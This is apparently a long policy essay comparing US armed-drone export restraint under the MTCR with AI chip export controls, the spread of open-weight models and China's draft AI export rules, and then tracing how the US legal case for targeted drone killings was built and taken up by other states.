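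Ford insisted that the 2020 policy was consistent with the guidelines. He argued that evidence can overcome a presumption, and compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. The guidelines do support him on national discretion. But a court needs evidence about a particular defendant to overcome the presumption of innocence, and the 2020 policy treated the presumption of denial as overcome for a whole class of aircraft before any particular buyer had applied. That is hard to reconcile with "rare occasions". Buyers still had to give assurances about end use, however, and officials still reviewed each sale.

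The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and, on 7 January 2025, issued a memorandum that went beyond drones. The administration directed officials to be more flexible, case by case, about exporting Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to certain partners with strong export controls. The memorandum still excluded complete production facilities. *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the White House's reasons as faster defence trade, stronger allies and a healthier American arms industry.

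On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. The State Department would judge each sale under general arms transfer policy, which takes account of non-proliferation. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the administration's stated aims of reliable delivery to foreign partners and American competitiveness. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China."

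Comparing drones to fighter aircraft mattered more than any change of threshold because the guidelines do not apply to manned aircraft. In ten years, officials had gone from reasoning about the responsibilities of the leading user to reasoning about the market share of a leading seller. Competition had spread policy mainly from later sellers to the first mover, whose policy they changed far more visibly than it had changed theirs.

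### The sales that followed

The largest prospective sale was to Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 drones of the MQ-9 Reaper family in the spring of 2025. Saudi Arabia had not yet signed a contract, but Stone and Catchpole reported that the September decision would allow the sale, which might form part of a $142 billion arms package announced that May. They also named the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe as likely customers. The United States had previously refused both Gulf states' requests for large drones.

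The United States approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March, before the September decision (Dent and Rumley, 2025, *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*). The presumption of denial was evidently no longer an absolute obstacle, though the reinterpretation in September made it easier to approve large orders routinely.

The regime did not account for every refusal. Dent and Rumley say that American officials also feared that adversaries would get hold of the technology, and Reuters gave that fear as the reason Washington had not supplied large drones to Ukraine. This weakens one of the examples in CSIS's case against the regime. CSIS blames MTCR restrictions for Ukraine flying Turkish TB2s instead of American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, but Washington might well have refused to supply its drones even without those restrictions.

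### What the refusals prevented

Critics of restraint say it gave the market to other sellers and stopped few governments from getting armed drones. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all American partners, bought Chinese drones. Dent and Rumley say many buyers in the region turned to China after the United States repeatedly rejected their requests.

When a supplier withholds sales, total sales fall only by the number that rivals don't make instead. For example, if a supplier withholds 20 sales and rivals make 80 percent of them, total sales fall by only 4, and the other 16 go ahead without the first supplier's conditions.

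Whether refusing was still worthwhile depends on how much harm the conditions would have prevented. Count each drone sold without conditions as one unit of harm, and suppose that American conditions would have removed a share e of it. Selling all 20 drones with conditions leaves 20(1 − e) units, while refusing leaves 16, because rivals sell that many without conditions. Refusal is therefore less harmful only if e is below 0.2 or, for any number of sales, below 1 − s, where s is the share of refused sales that rivals fill. When rivals fill most of the gap, even fairly weak conditions can make selling less harmful. But a seller that doubts its customers' promises should assume a low e. Robert Menendez, then a Democratic senator, warned in 2020 that the new policy would send deadly weapons to human rights abusers, and Kimball notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had bombed civilian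 targets in Yemen.

The calculation treats every drone as equally harmful and leaves out the example that either choice sets. It also depends on s, which nobody has measured well. Governments rarely publish their refusals. The refusal of Jordan's request became public only because a member of Congress, Duncan Hunter, released a letter about it. Other governments may never have asked because they expected a refusal, so even N is uncertain.

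When a country buys from China after an American refusal, the refusal may not have caused the purchase. The United States had avoided supplying Nigeria with armed drones, which fits the substitution argument. But officers and analysts interviewed by E-International Relations also liked Chinese drones because they were affordable, readily available and free of American scrutiny. Nigeria might have chosen them even if the United States had offered its own. For the same reason, the finding by Horowitz and colleagues that 11 of 18 new owners bought from China does not give a value for s.

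A substitute drone may also be inferior. Saudi Arabia had already bought Chinese drones when it asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, so the earlier purchases clearly had not met all of its demand. The American refusals had kept a more capable aircraft from it for years, although it still acquired armed drones.

The share also changes over time, partly because of the refusals themselves, and a single value of s for the whole period would hide this. CSIS argues that American restraint spurred drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China. If so, early refusals prevented or delayed many sales when few rivals existed, and later ones prevented far fewer. Alberque and Wright similarly credit the regime with slowing missile programmes and making them more expensive.

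Relaxing the rule in 2020 could not simply reverse the process. Stohl argued that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, to which Category I had never applied, and that the change would not open markets that China and Israel already dominated. The TB2's success supports her point about size. The rule cannot explain why American companies did not sell a cheap drone below the threshold, although other export controls and the companies' own choices might.

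### Did other members reinterpret the rule too?

Opponents of the 2020 decision worried less about the particular sales than about the precedent. According to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to reinterpret the agreement alone. Stohl warned that the decision would let others ignore international restraints. If one member can decide that slow drones are not Category I, another can decide the same about a missile it wants to sell. Alberque and Wright expected such decisions to start a broader move by members away from the presumption of denial.

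There is little evidence that other members have followed. Turkey is the strongest candidate, because Pakistan acquired the Turkish Akinci drone in 2022. The manufacturer, Baykar, advertises a payload of well over a tonne, which would put the Akinci in Category I. Turkey may have judged the sale one of the rare exceptions that the guidelines allow, or it may have given the presumption of denial little weight. The sale came after the American reinterpretation, but this does not show that Turkey borrowed the American reasoning. It had a new product, a willing customer and full discretion under the guidelines.

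The clearest case so far of a country following the American example on drone exports is the United States itself, which later relaxed its approach to missile exports too. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that easier rules for drones could legitimise easier rules for conventionally armed missiles. In September 2021 Australia announced that it would buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 1,000 kilometres. SIPRI saw a risk that the sale would further undermine the norm against missile exports. The 2025 memorandum then extended the more flexible approach to missiles in general. This sequence matches Van Diepen's warning, although Australia is a close ally and might have received the Tomahawks anyway.

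Those who warned about precedent may also have overestimated the other members' restraint. If Wilson and Swope are right that no other member shared the strict American reading, the others had little restraint to abandon. Ford, however, says that most participants had treated the presumption as a simple prohibition. Members do not publish enough about their refusals to show which account is right.

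### China's controls of October 2026

China has meanwhile tightened some of its own export rules. On 19 October 2026 it announced revised controls on drones and drone parts, effective 18 November. The commerce ministry issued them jointly with the customs administration and the Central Military Commission's equipment department, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

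*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, sets out China's thresholds for controlling drone exports. Exporters need a licence for any drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight for three hours or more. A simpler procedure, in which the exporter files information before each shipment, applies to drones that can stay up for between 30 minutes and three hours and can take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour. The controls also cover specialised autopilots and engines, drones with large spray tanks, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft.

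Some of this does look like a template. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods that China has not joined, uses the same 30-minute minimum and gust speed in its control list. China is unlikely to have settled on 46.3 kilometres per hour (25 knots) independently. It has evidently borrowed the technical language of a Western-led regime, which is useful to any government that has to tell customs officers what to stop.

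China has not adopted the presumption of denial. The ministry said that it would approve applications that met the requirements, and the revision loosened procedures for drones now common in farming and power-line inspection. The rules cover dual-use goods, while China licenses finished weapons, such as its armed Wing Loong drones, separately. The rules will therefore probably affect people who build weapons from commercial parts more than they affect an air force that buys a complete system.

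The ministry's stated reasons were national security, China's non-proliferation obligations and opposition to the illegal use of drones for non-peaceful purposes. It did not cite the American example, and by then the United States had been treating drones like fighter aircraft for more than a year. The ministry may also have had other motives. On the same day, China placed new controls on tunnel-boring machines, for which Chinese manufacturers hold nearly 70 per cent of world sales. That suggests a general expansion of export licensing, which would also give Beijing leverage over countries that depend on Chinese parts. A government can come to favour export controls once it has a dominant industry to protect and technology that could be turned against it, whether or not an earlier seller showed restraint. A Chinese refusal to sell armed drones to a government that wanted them would be better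 evidence of restraint, but the October rules do not require one.

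## How export controls and downloadable models repeat the supplier problem in AI

When the United States refused to sell a Reaper, it withheld a whole weapon. In AI, a government or company can withhold chips, rented computing power, the use of a finished model, or the model's weights (its trained parameters). Someone who cannot get one of these can often make do with another, so there are more ways around a refusal.

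Advanced chips are the part of frontier AI that most resembles drone aircraft, because few companies can make them and customs officers can stop them at a border. But the same chip can recommend products to online shoppers or help train a frontier model, and its owner does not have to return to the seller for supplies, as a drone's owner does for missiles. Chips are also easier to hide than a drone with a 20-metre wingspan. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

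In remote computing, a customer rents time on chips in someone else's data centre. In January 2009 the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. It repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that reading, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a third country. The nearest parallel among drones is Turkey's loan of pilots to Libya, but a data centre's operator can cut off a customer in minutes.

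A developer that runs a model on its own computers and sells only the answers keeps the most control. It can screen requests, refuse them and close accounts, which is finer control than the "kill switch" that Turkish officials have described in exported drones.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer choose who gets them, because copies cost almost nothing. But users still need hardware to run the model. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, at more than two trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding the model in memory takes at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government that controls the supply of chips therefore has some control over the use of published models, even though nobody can recall them.

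### What the United States now withholds

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the restrictions as expanding "in fits and starts" since then. In its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

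In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on China itself, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, much as Washington had done for slow drones in 2020. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the eligible chips include the H200, and the conditions are proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and safeguards on who buys the chips and who can use them remotely.

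Chinese companies could not avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery abroad. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that the requirement covered chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But it applied only to buying chips, and these companies could still rent them.

The November rule was aimed at rented computing. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to a Chinese-owned company. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies. It also covers data centres that take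 on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, and centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units, where a chip's units are its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common threshold for a frontier training run. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary business but not enough to train a leading model. Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centres count as one, and that the rule covers American chips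 no matter how small a part of a foreign-built server they are.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is American-owned. It formally deletes the 2025 control on model weights, which settles US policy on controlling chips rather than models.

It is too early to measure how much the rule hurts Chinese developers, because it took effect only in November 2026 and BIS can still grant licences.

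### Open-weight models as the rival supplier

Users who cannot get a closed American model can download an open-weight one, the best of which are Chinese, just as governments that could not buy American drones turned to China or Turkey.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier in days. It scores models from different years on a single scale and counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

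The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so the starting lag shows no clear trend.

Other measures of how far open models lag behind closed ones give different results. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked near ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The programmer Simon Willison reports an index that placed Kimi K3.1 Pro behind only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, just before Kimi's weights were released.

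In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that figure in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, so the gap may since have narrowed. A model half a year behind can still do harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

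If these figures are right, a leading developer that refuses someone a capability delays that person by about three months in general and about half a year in cybersecurity. The person can then download a comparable model and keep it, with no conditions that the supplier can enforce. For armed drones, the equivalent wait was about a decade.

The wait may be longer when the leader does not release the model. Raschka measures the wait from a closed model's public release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Rivals also cannot study a model that nobody outside the company can use, or train on its answers.

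The substitution arithmetic from the drone case also applies to AI, but the delay before a substitute appears must be included. Suppose a developer refuses 100 people for a year, and 90 of them switch as soon as an open-weight model catches up. If the lag is three months, the refusal prevents 300 user-months before the switch and 90 after it (ten people for nine months). That total of 390 compares with 1,200 if nobody had an alternative. If the lag is six and a half months, the refusal prevents 705. The 90 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real share.

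After the switch, refusing does less harm than serving all 100 with safeguards only if those safeguards would prevent less than a tenth of the harm. A developer that runs the model itself and watches for misuse can probably prevent more than that. This favours refusing a dangerous capability early and offering it under supervision once a free substitute exists. Refusing early is much more useful if somebody takes advantage of the delay, for instance to get security fixes onto people's computers.

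### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, three days before the commerce ministry announced its revised drone controls. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

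The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Rong counts Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as over the parameter threshold. The draft bans some exports outright, including models trained on what the state classes as core data.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry considers it an export to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface. BIS had treated remote computing in much the same way since 2009, but narrowed that position a month after China published its draft.

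The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The downloadable versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are therefore exempt, but ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, is not. A company publishing restricted technology for the first time would still need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company files.

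This exemption matters more to the supplier problem than anything else in the draft. It leaves alone the free models that undercut American restraint and puts the burden on private transfers of closed technology. However, it would make new open-weight releases subject to Beijing's approval, which Beijing could later make harder to get.

### Do the Chinese rules copy the American ones?

China did not get the idea of licensing from the chip controls. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson says that officials have repeatedly revised the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports since 2001. The spokesperson comes close to admitting some borrowing, saying that all major economies control such exports to some degree and that China consults common international practice, but names no country.

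China's proposed counterpart to the 2025 American control on model weights seems to have borrowed its threshold of 10^26 operations from American rules. The American control started at that number, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used it to decide which developers had to report their training. By 2026 it also appeared in California law, so Chinese officials could have found it in several American sources. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had never enforced the American control and deleted it a month after China proposed its own.

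The November rule tracks American chips into any country and through later changes of use, whereas under the Chinese draft the ministry asks whether restricted technology is leaving China. The draft also requires companies to register when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign party. Rong links the new controls to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026. That episode would explain the registration requirement without any American example.

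China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 are a better match. Under the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 61, a foreign company needed a Chinese licence to sell certain goods to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The announcement also covered some goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology. American export law has both kinds of rule, a minimum-content rule and a "foreign direct product" rule, and Washington had used them to keep chips from Chinese companies.

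| | US remote-access rule, November 2026 | China's AI draft, October 2026 | China's rare-earth rules, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Advanced chips for data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies | Moving restricted AI technology out of China | Certain foreign goods with Chinese rare earths or technology |
| Reach abroad | Worldwide, with no minimum content | Transfers from China to other countries | Worldwide, from 0.1 per cent of value |
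| Ownership test | The customer's headquarters or ultimate parent | A change of control to a foreign party | Branches and majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies |
| Usual decision | Case by case | Licence, automatic for open-sourcing | Refusal for foreign militaries, case by case for advanced chips |
| Status | In force | Draft, with registration in the meantime | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |

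China probably did not arrive at this combination independently, and it used it against the United States, which had used it most. But Beijing had long condemned the American versions as overreach, and it suspended its own during a trade truce. It copied the American approach without conceding that the United States was entitled to use it. In the terms used for drones, this is competition, and it is poor evidence that China accepts worldwide export rules as legitimate.

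### Time bought and rivals built

The best evidence that export controls delay rivals comes from chips. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has been in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. American companies would probably have bought the most chips anyway, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the controls. Stronger evidence is that people pay to smuggle Nvidia chips through Malaysia or rent them in foreign data centres, which they would not do if Chinese chips worked as well.

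The argument that export controls strengthen rivals relies mainly on evidence about AI models. *Kimi K3*, an Interconnects newsletter article on that model's release in July 2026, describes Moonshot as competing "toe to toe" with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. Mozilla finds that the best open-weight model is three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing to a cheaper alternative.

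This evidence shows that strong rivals exist, but not that export controls created them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier was Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. It came from an American company that gave it away, not from a customer that had been refused supply. Scarce chips may have pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, but they had commercial reasons to want cheaper training anyway.

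The argument about rivals is more plausible for chips. Each Nvidia sale that Washington blocks leaves a customer for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. But a competitive chip industry takes many years to build, whereas a competitive model has lately taken months. Refusing to sell chips today is a little like refusing to sell drones in 2005, when buyers had few other suppliers. Refusing access to a model is more like refusing to sell drones in 2020, when buyers had more alternatives.

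Under the November rule, data centres that already rent to Chinese companies need licences by 17 February 2027. If Chinese developers depend heavily on overseas computing, their releases should slow during 2027 and open-weight models should fall further behind the frontier. This may not happen if BIS approves most applications or smuggling makes up for the lost computing.

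## How the legal case for targeted killing was built and reused

A government that has bought an armed drone still needs a legal justification for using it in another country. The best-known justification is American, but the United States borrowed part of it from Israel, whose policy of targeted killing it had at first condemned.

### Israel's policy and the American ban

Israel began openly acknowledging targeted killings in late 2000, soon after the start of the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising. *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence?* (Schmidt and Trenta, 2018) describes how Israeli forces killed "ticking bombs", people they believed were about to attack, and then also "ticking infrastructures", the people who organised attacks. In July 2001 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, expressed distress at the killings, and the US ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, called them extrajudicial.

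The United States also had its own ban on assassination, which President Gerald Ford issued by executive order in 1976 after a Senate inquiry exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders. The order did not define assassination, and later presidents could reinterpret it without telling anyone.

*Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) argues that the ban nevertheless constrained officials until 2001. The Reagan administration planned to pay Lebanese teams to kill the people behind attacks on American facilities, but abandoned the plan after a prospective contractor set off an unapproved car bomb that killed 80 people. Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. One senior CIA officer later said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden.

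In *Death by Reinterpretation*, Trenta (2021) argues that Banka and Quinn badly underrate the Reagan years. In his view, Reagan's officials formally kept the ban on assassination but narrowed what counted as assassination, setting precedents that others used after 2001. The two accounts partly measure different things, since Banka and Quinn look mainly at which killings went ahead and Trenta at which arguments officials developed. Trenta's evidence matters more for the history of the legal case, because it shows that the CIA's general counsel was already arguing in the 1980s that killing terrorists could be self-defence. The lawyers of 2001 could build on that argument.

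After the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the CIA to kill members of al-Qaeda. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later recalled the reasoning that such a killing in wartime was war and not assassination. Officials admitted in private that their legal rationale was the same as Israel's.

The Obama administration's legal memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen, cited a 2006 ruling on targeted killing by Israel's Supreme Court. The court had refused to approve or forbid the practice in general, and required reliable information, proportionate force and an investigation after each strike. But it also held that a member of a terrorist organisation who rested between attacks was preparing for the next one, and so could remain a target throughout. The American programme was already several years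 old when the court ruled, but the ruling helped American lawyers defend it.

### Making the practice familiar

The Bush administration never announced that it had narrowed the assassination ban. In November 2002, just after the first strike in Yemen, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, praised the operation on CNN. That upset the Yemeni government, which had agreed to claim the strike as its own. Senior American officials then avoided discussing any targeted killing on the record for almost a decade.

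Newspapers reported the strikes anyway. Banka and Quinn call this mixture of official secrecy and public knowledge "quasi-secrecy" and describe how it can make a forbidden practice seem ordinary. In their account, a government first changes its policy in secret. Reporters find out, and officials refuse to confirm or deny the reports. Officials then leak flattering details anonymously while keeping the programme classified. If little opposition has formed by then, the government admits the practice and defends it, but still decides which facts to release.

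Under Obama, officials gradually moved from denying the drone programme to defending it. His first press secretary, Robert Gibbs, had instructions not to acknowledge that the programme existed. Yet the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius found the White House willing to discuss it when the coverage stressed the strikes' precision. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave a short legal defence in 2010, and Brennan gave a fuller one in September 2011. Brennan did not plainly admit to the strikes until April 2012. Officials first published figures for deaths in July 2016, and these drew little attention, perhaps because many people assumed that the government had admitted everything long before.

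This approach left critics without agreed facts or an official who would argue with them. In November 2013 the Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 2 to make the CIA disclose how many people its strikes had killed or injured. The full Senate dropped the requirement after the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, lobbied against it. A 2012 poll found that 83 per cent of Americans supported Obama's policy, and a differently worded Gallup poll found 65 per cent support a year later.

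Banka and Quinn conclude that targeted killing won acceptance through quasi-secrecy. The polls cannot establish that, because most Americans might have approved of killing al-Qaeda members in 2002 if Bush had asked them. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that secrecy did not prevent acceptance. Banka and Quinn do not claim that either administration planned the whole sequence, and they study only American opinion.

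### What each part of the argument permits

American officials eventually defended the strikes by arguing that the United States was in an armed conflict without a fixed battlefield, that a threat could be imminent even if no attack was close, and that a state could use force inside a country that was unable or unwilling to deal with the threat.

Whether a state is in an armed conflict affects whom it may lawfully kill. In war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters for being enemy fighters, even when those fighters are asleep. Outside war, human rights law allows lethal force only in narrow circumstances, mainly to save life. After the 2002 strike in Yemen, the UN investigator Asma Jahangir warned of an "alarming precedent", nine years before the better-known warnings of 2011. In its April 2003 reply, the State Department would not discuss the strike but said the United States was at war with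 al-Qaeda, which operated in more than 60 countries. It said American forces could therefore target al-Qaeda members unless they had surrendered or could no longer fight.

The main objection is that a government cannot create a war wherever its enemy travels. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires fighting of a certain intensity and a group organised enough to be a party to it. Six men in a car in Yemen in 2002 were far from any such fighting.

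Imminence concerns when a state may act. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They usually take the test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. By that test, the need for force must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. Bush's 2002 national security strategy called for adapting the concept of imminence to modern enemies but did not define the new standard.

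Obama's officials did define "imminent". In a white paper from November 2011, leaked in early 2013, the Justice Department wrote that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Eric Holder, the attorney general, said officials should instead consider the window of opportunity to act, the harm that missing it might cause, and the likelihood that a strike would prevent future attacks. Under this definition, a state could kill someone whose next plot was months away or unknown to it, on the ground that it might never find the person again.

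Birdsall (2022), in *New technologies and legal justification*, objects that this view of imminence removes the limit in time and confuses imminence with necessity and proportionality, which are separate conditions. If officials believe that a man is always planning attacks, and that they may have only one chance to hit him, then on this view the threat becomes imminent on the day they find him. The timing then depends on the intelligence and aircraft of the state carrying out the strike, and hardly at all on what the man is about to do.

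The administration later partly reversed its position. In 2016 Koh's successor, Brian Egan, included the immediacy of the threat among the factors to weigh. That December, however, the White House said in a legal report that a state already lawfully using force against a group did not have to reassess imminence before each new strike, as long as hostilities continued.

Under the claim about unable or unwilling states, a state may use force on another's territory without the host's consent or the UN Security Council's approval. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has taken a stricter view. In 2005, for instance, it held that Uganda could not justify its use of force in Congo as self-defence, because there was not enough evidence that Congo was responsible for the armed groups that had attacked Uganda. Some of the court's judges have disagreed, including Rosalyn Higgins,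 who pointed out that Article 51 does not say the attacker must be a state. Since 2001 governments have become much more willing to accept self-defence against armed groups, but many still reject the "unable or unwilling" test, partly because the state that wants to strike decides whether the test is met.

The United States did not always need this claim, because the governments of Yemen and Pakistan had privately agreed to strikes on condition that Washington did not acknowledge them. Consent is a much less controversial basis for using force abroad, but secret consent makes a poor precedent because neither government can cite it openly.

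The three claims also overlap. If the United States was at war with a target's organisation, it did not legally need to show an imminent threat. Egan accepted this when he called imminence an important matter of policy even where the law did not require it.

### The limits of 2013

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside active war zones than his lawyers thought the law required. The rules allowed a strike only if the target posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture was infeasible, no other government could effectively deal with the threat, and there was near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

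Later presidents could change these rules because they were policy. Donald Trump replaced them in 2017 and no longer required each target to pose an imminent threat. In 2019 he ended a requirement to publish yearly figures on strikes outside war zones and the deaths they caused. Joe Biden restored tighter rules in 2022, and Trump loosened them again in early 2025. Neither president gave up the broad legal claims, which proved more durable than the restraint Brennan had hoped other countries would copy.

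### Who took up the wider idea of imminence

In his 2011 speech, Brennan said that other governments increasingly accepted a more flexible idea of imminence. But Michael Hayden, who had directed the CIA under Bush, said that no government agreed with the American legal rationale except Afghanistan's and perhaps Israel's.

Schmidt and Trenta tested Brennan's claim against the statements and conduct of four American allies (Australia, Britain, France and Israel) and four other powers (Brazil, China, India and Russia), and also considered Pakistan. They looked for signs of the American approach, such as an emphasis on windows of opportunity and on preventing future disasters. They found that Britain, Australia and Israel had accepted the wider idea in both their legal positions and their practice. France, India and Pakistan had accepted it in practice without setting out clear legal opinions,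 while Brazil had not accepted it. The article is inconsistent on China. Its abstract lists China among the states that largely followed the American model, but it concludes that China had not so far copied American targeted killing.

These findings are clearer evidence of agreement than of copying. Israel was carrying out pre-emptive strikes on its enemies decades before Obama took office. India's finance minister claimed a right of pre-emption in 2002, which fits Bush's doctrine better than the later arguments of Obama's lawyers. Schmidt and Trenta even see the American rationale in Dutch, Danish and Belgian air strikes in Iraq, although those governments acted at Iraq's request. The two scholars say they are not offering a direct causal theory, and suggest that terrorist threats and new weapons also pushed governments towards looser rules.

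Explicit appeals to the American example are better evidence. Vladimir Putin said that if preventive force was going to become accepted practice, Russia reserved the right to use it too. In May 2011, days after American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan, Yashwant Sinha, a senior Indian opposition politician, argued that India could not be denied a right that the United States had. Schmidt and Trenta also cite the legal scholar Michael Scharf, who found that states had pointed to American practice when justifying attacks on armed groups across a border. His examples are Turkey in Iraq and Colombia in Ecuador, both in 2008, and Kenya in Somalia in 2011. The governments borrowed a reason for crossing a border, and none of these cases depended on armed drones.

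The states that borrowed these arguments also did so inconsistently. Russia used the "unable or unwilling" argument in 2002 to threaten Georgia over Chechen fighters there, but backed away from it when an American-led coalition was fighting Islamic State in Syria. In 2013 Putin said Russia would not use drones the way other countries did.

Fisk and Ramos (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, go further and describe preventive self-defence as a "cascading norm". Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm cascades once roughly a third of the world's states accept it, which would be about 64 states. Schmidt and Trenta use the same threshold but found clear legal acceptance in only four states, including the United States. They argue that powerful states and states that fight terrorists should count for more. That is reasonable for predicting what governments will do, but a weak basis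 for saying that the world has accepted a rule. They also chose to study many of the states with the most to gain from the norm.

### Britain's strike in Syria

Britain is the best-documented case of a state moving towards the American argument. On 21 August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Raqqa, Syria. Another Briton, Ruhul Amin, also died. In 2013 Parliament had voted against military action in Syria, and in 2014 it had approved air strikes only in Iraq.

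On 7 September, David Cameron told the House of Commons about the strike and called it a "new departure". He said that Khan had been directing attacks on Britain, that Syria had no government Britain could work with, and that there were no troops on the ground to arrest him. He argued that the strike was therefore self-defence, and separate from the coalition's campaign. These were recognisably the American claims, except that Cameron did not claim to be fighting a global war.

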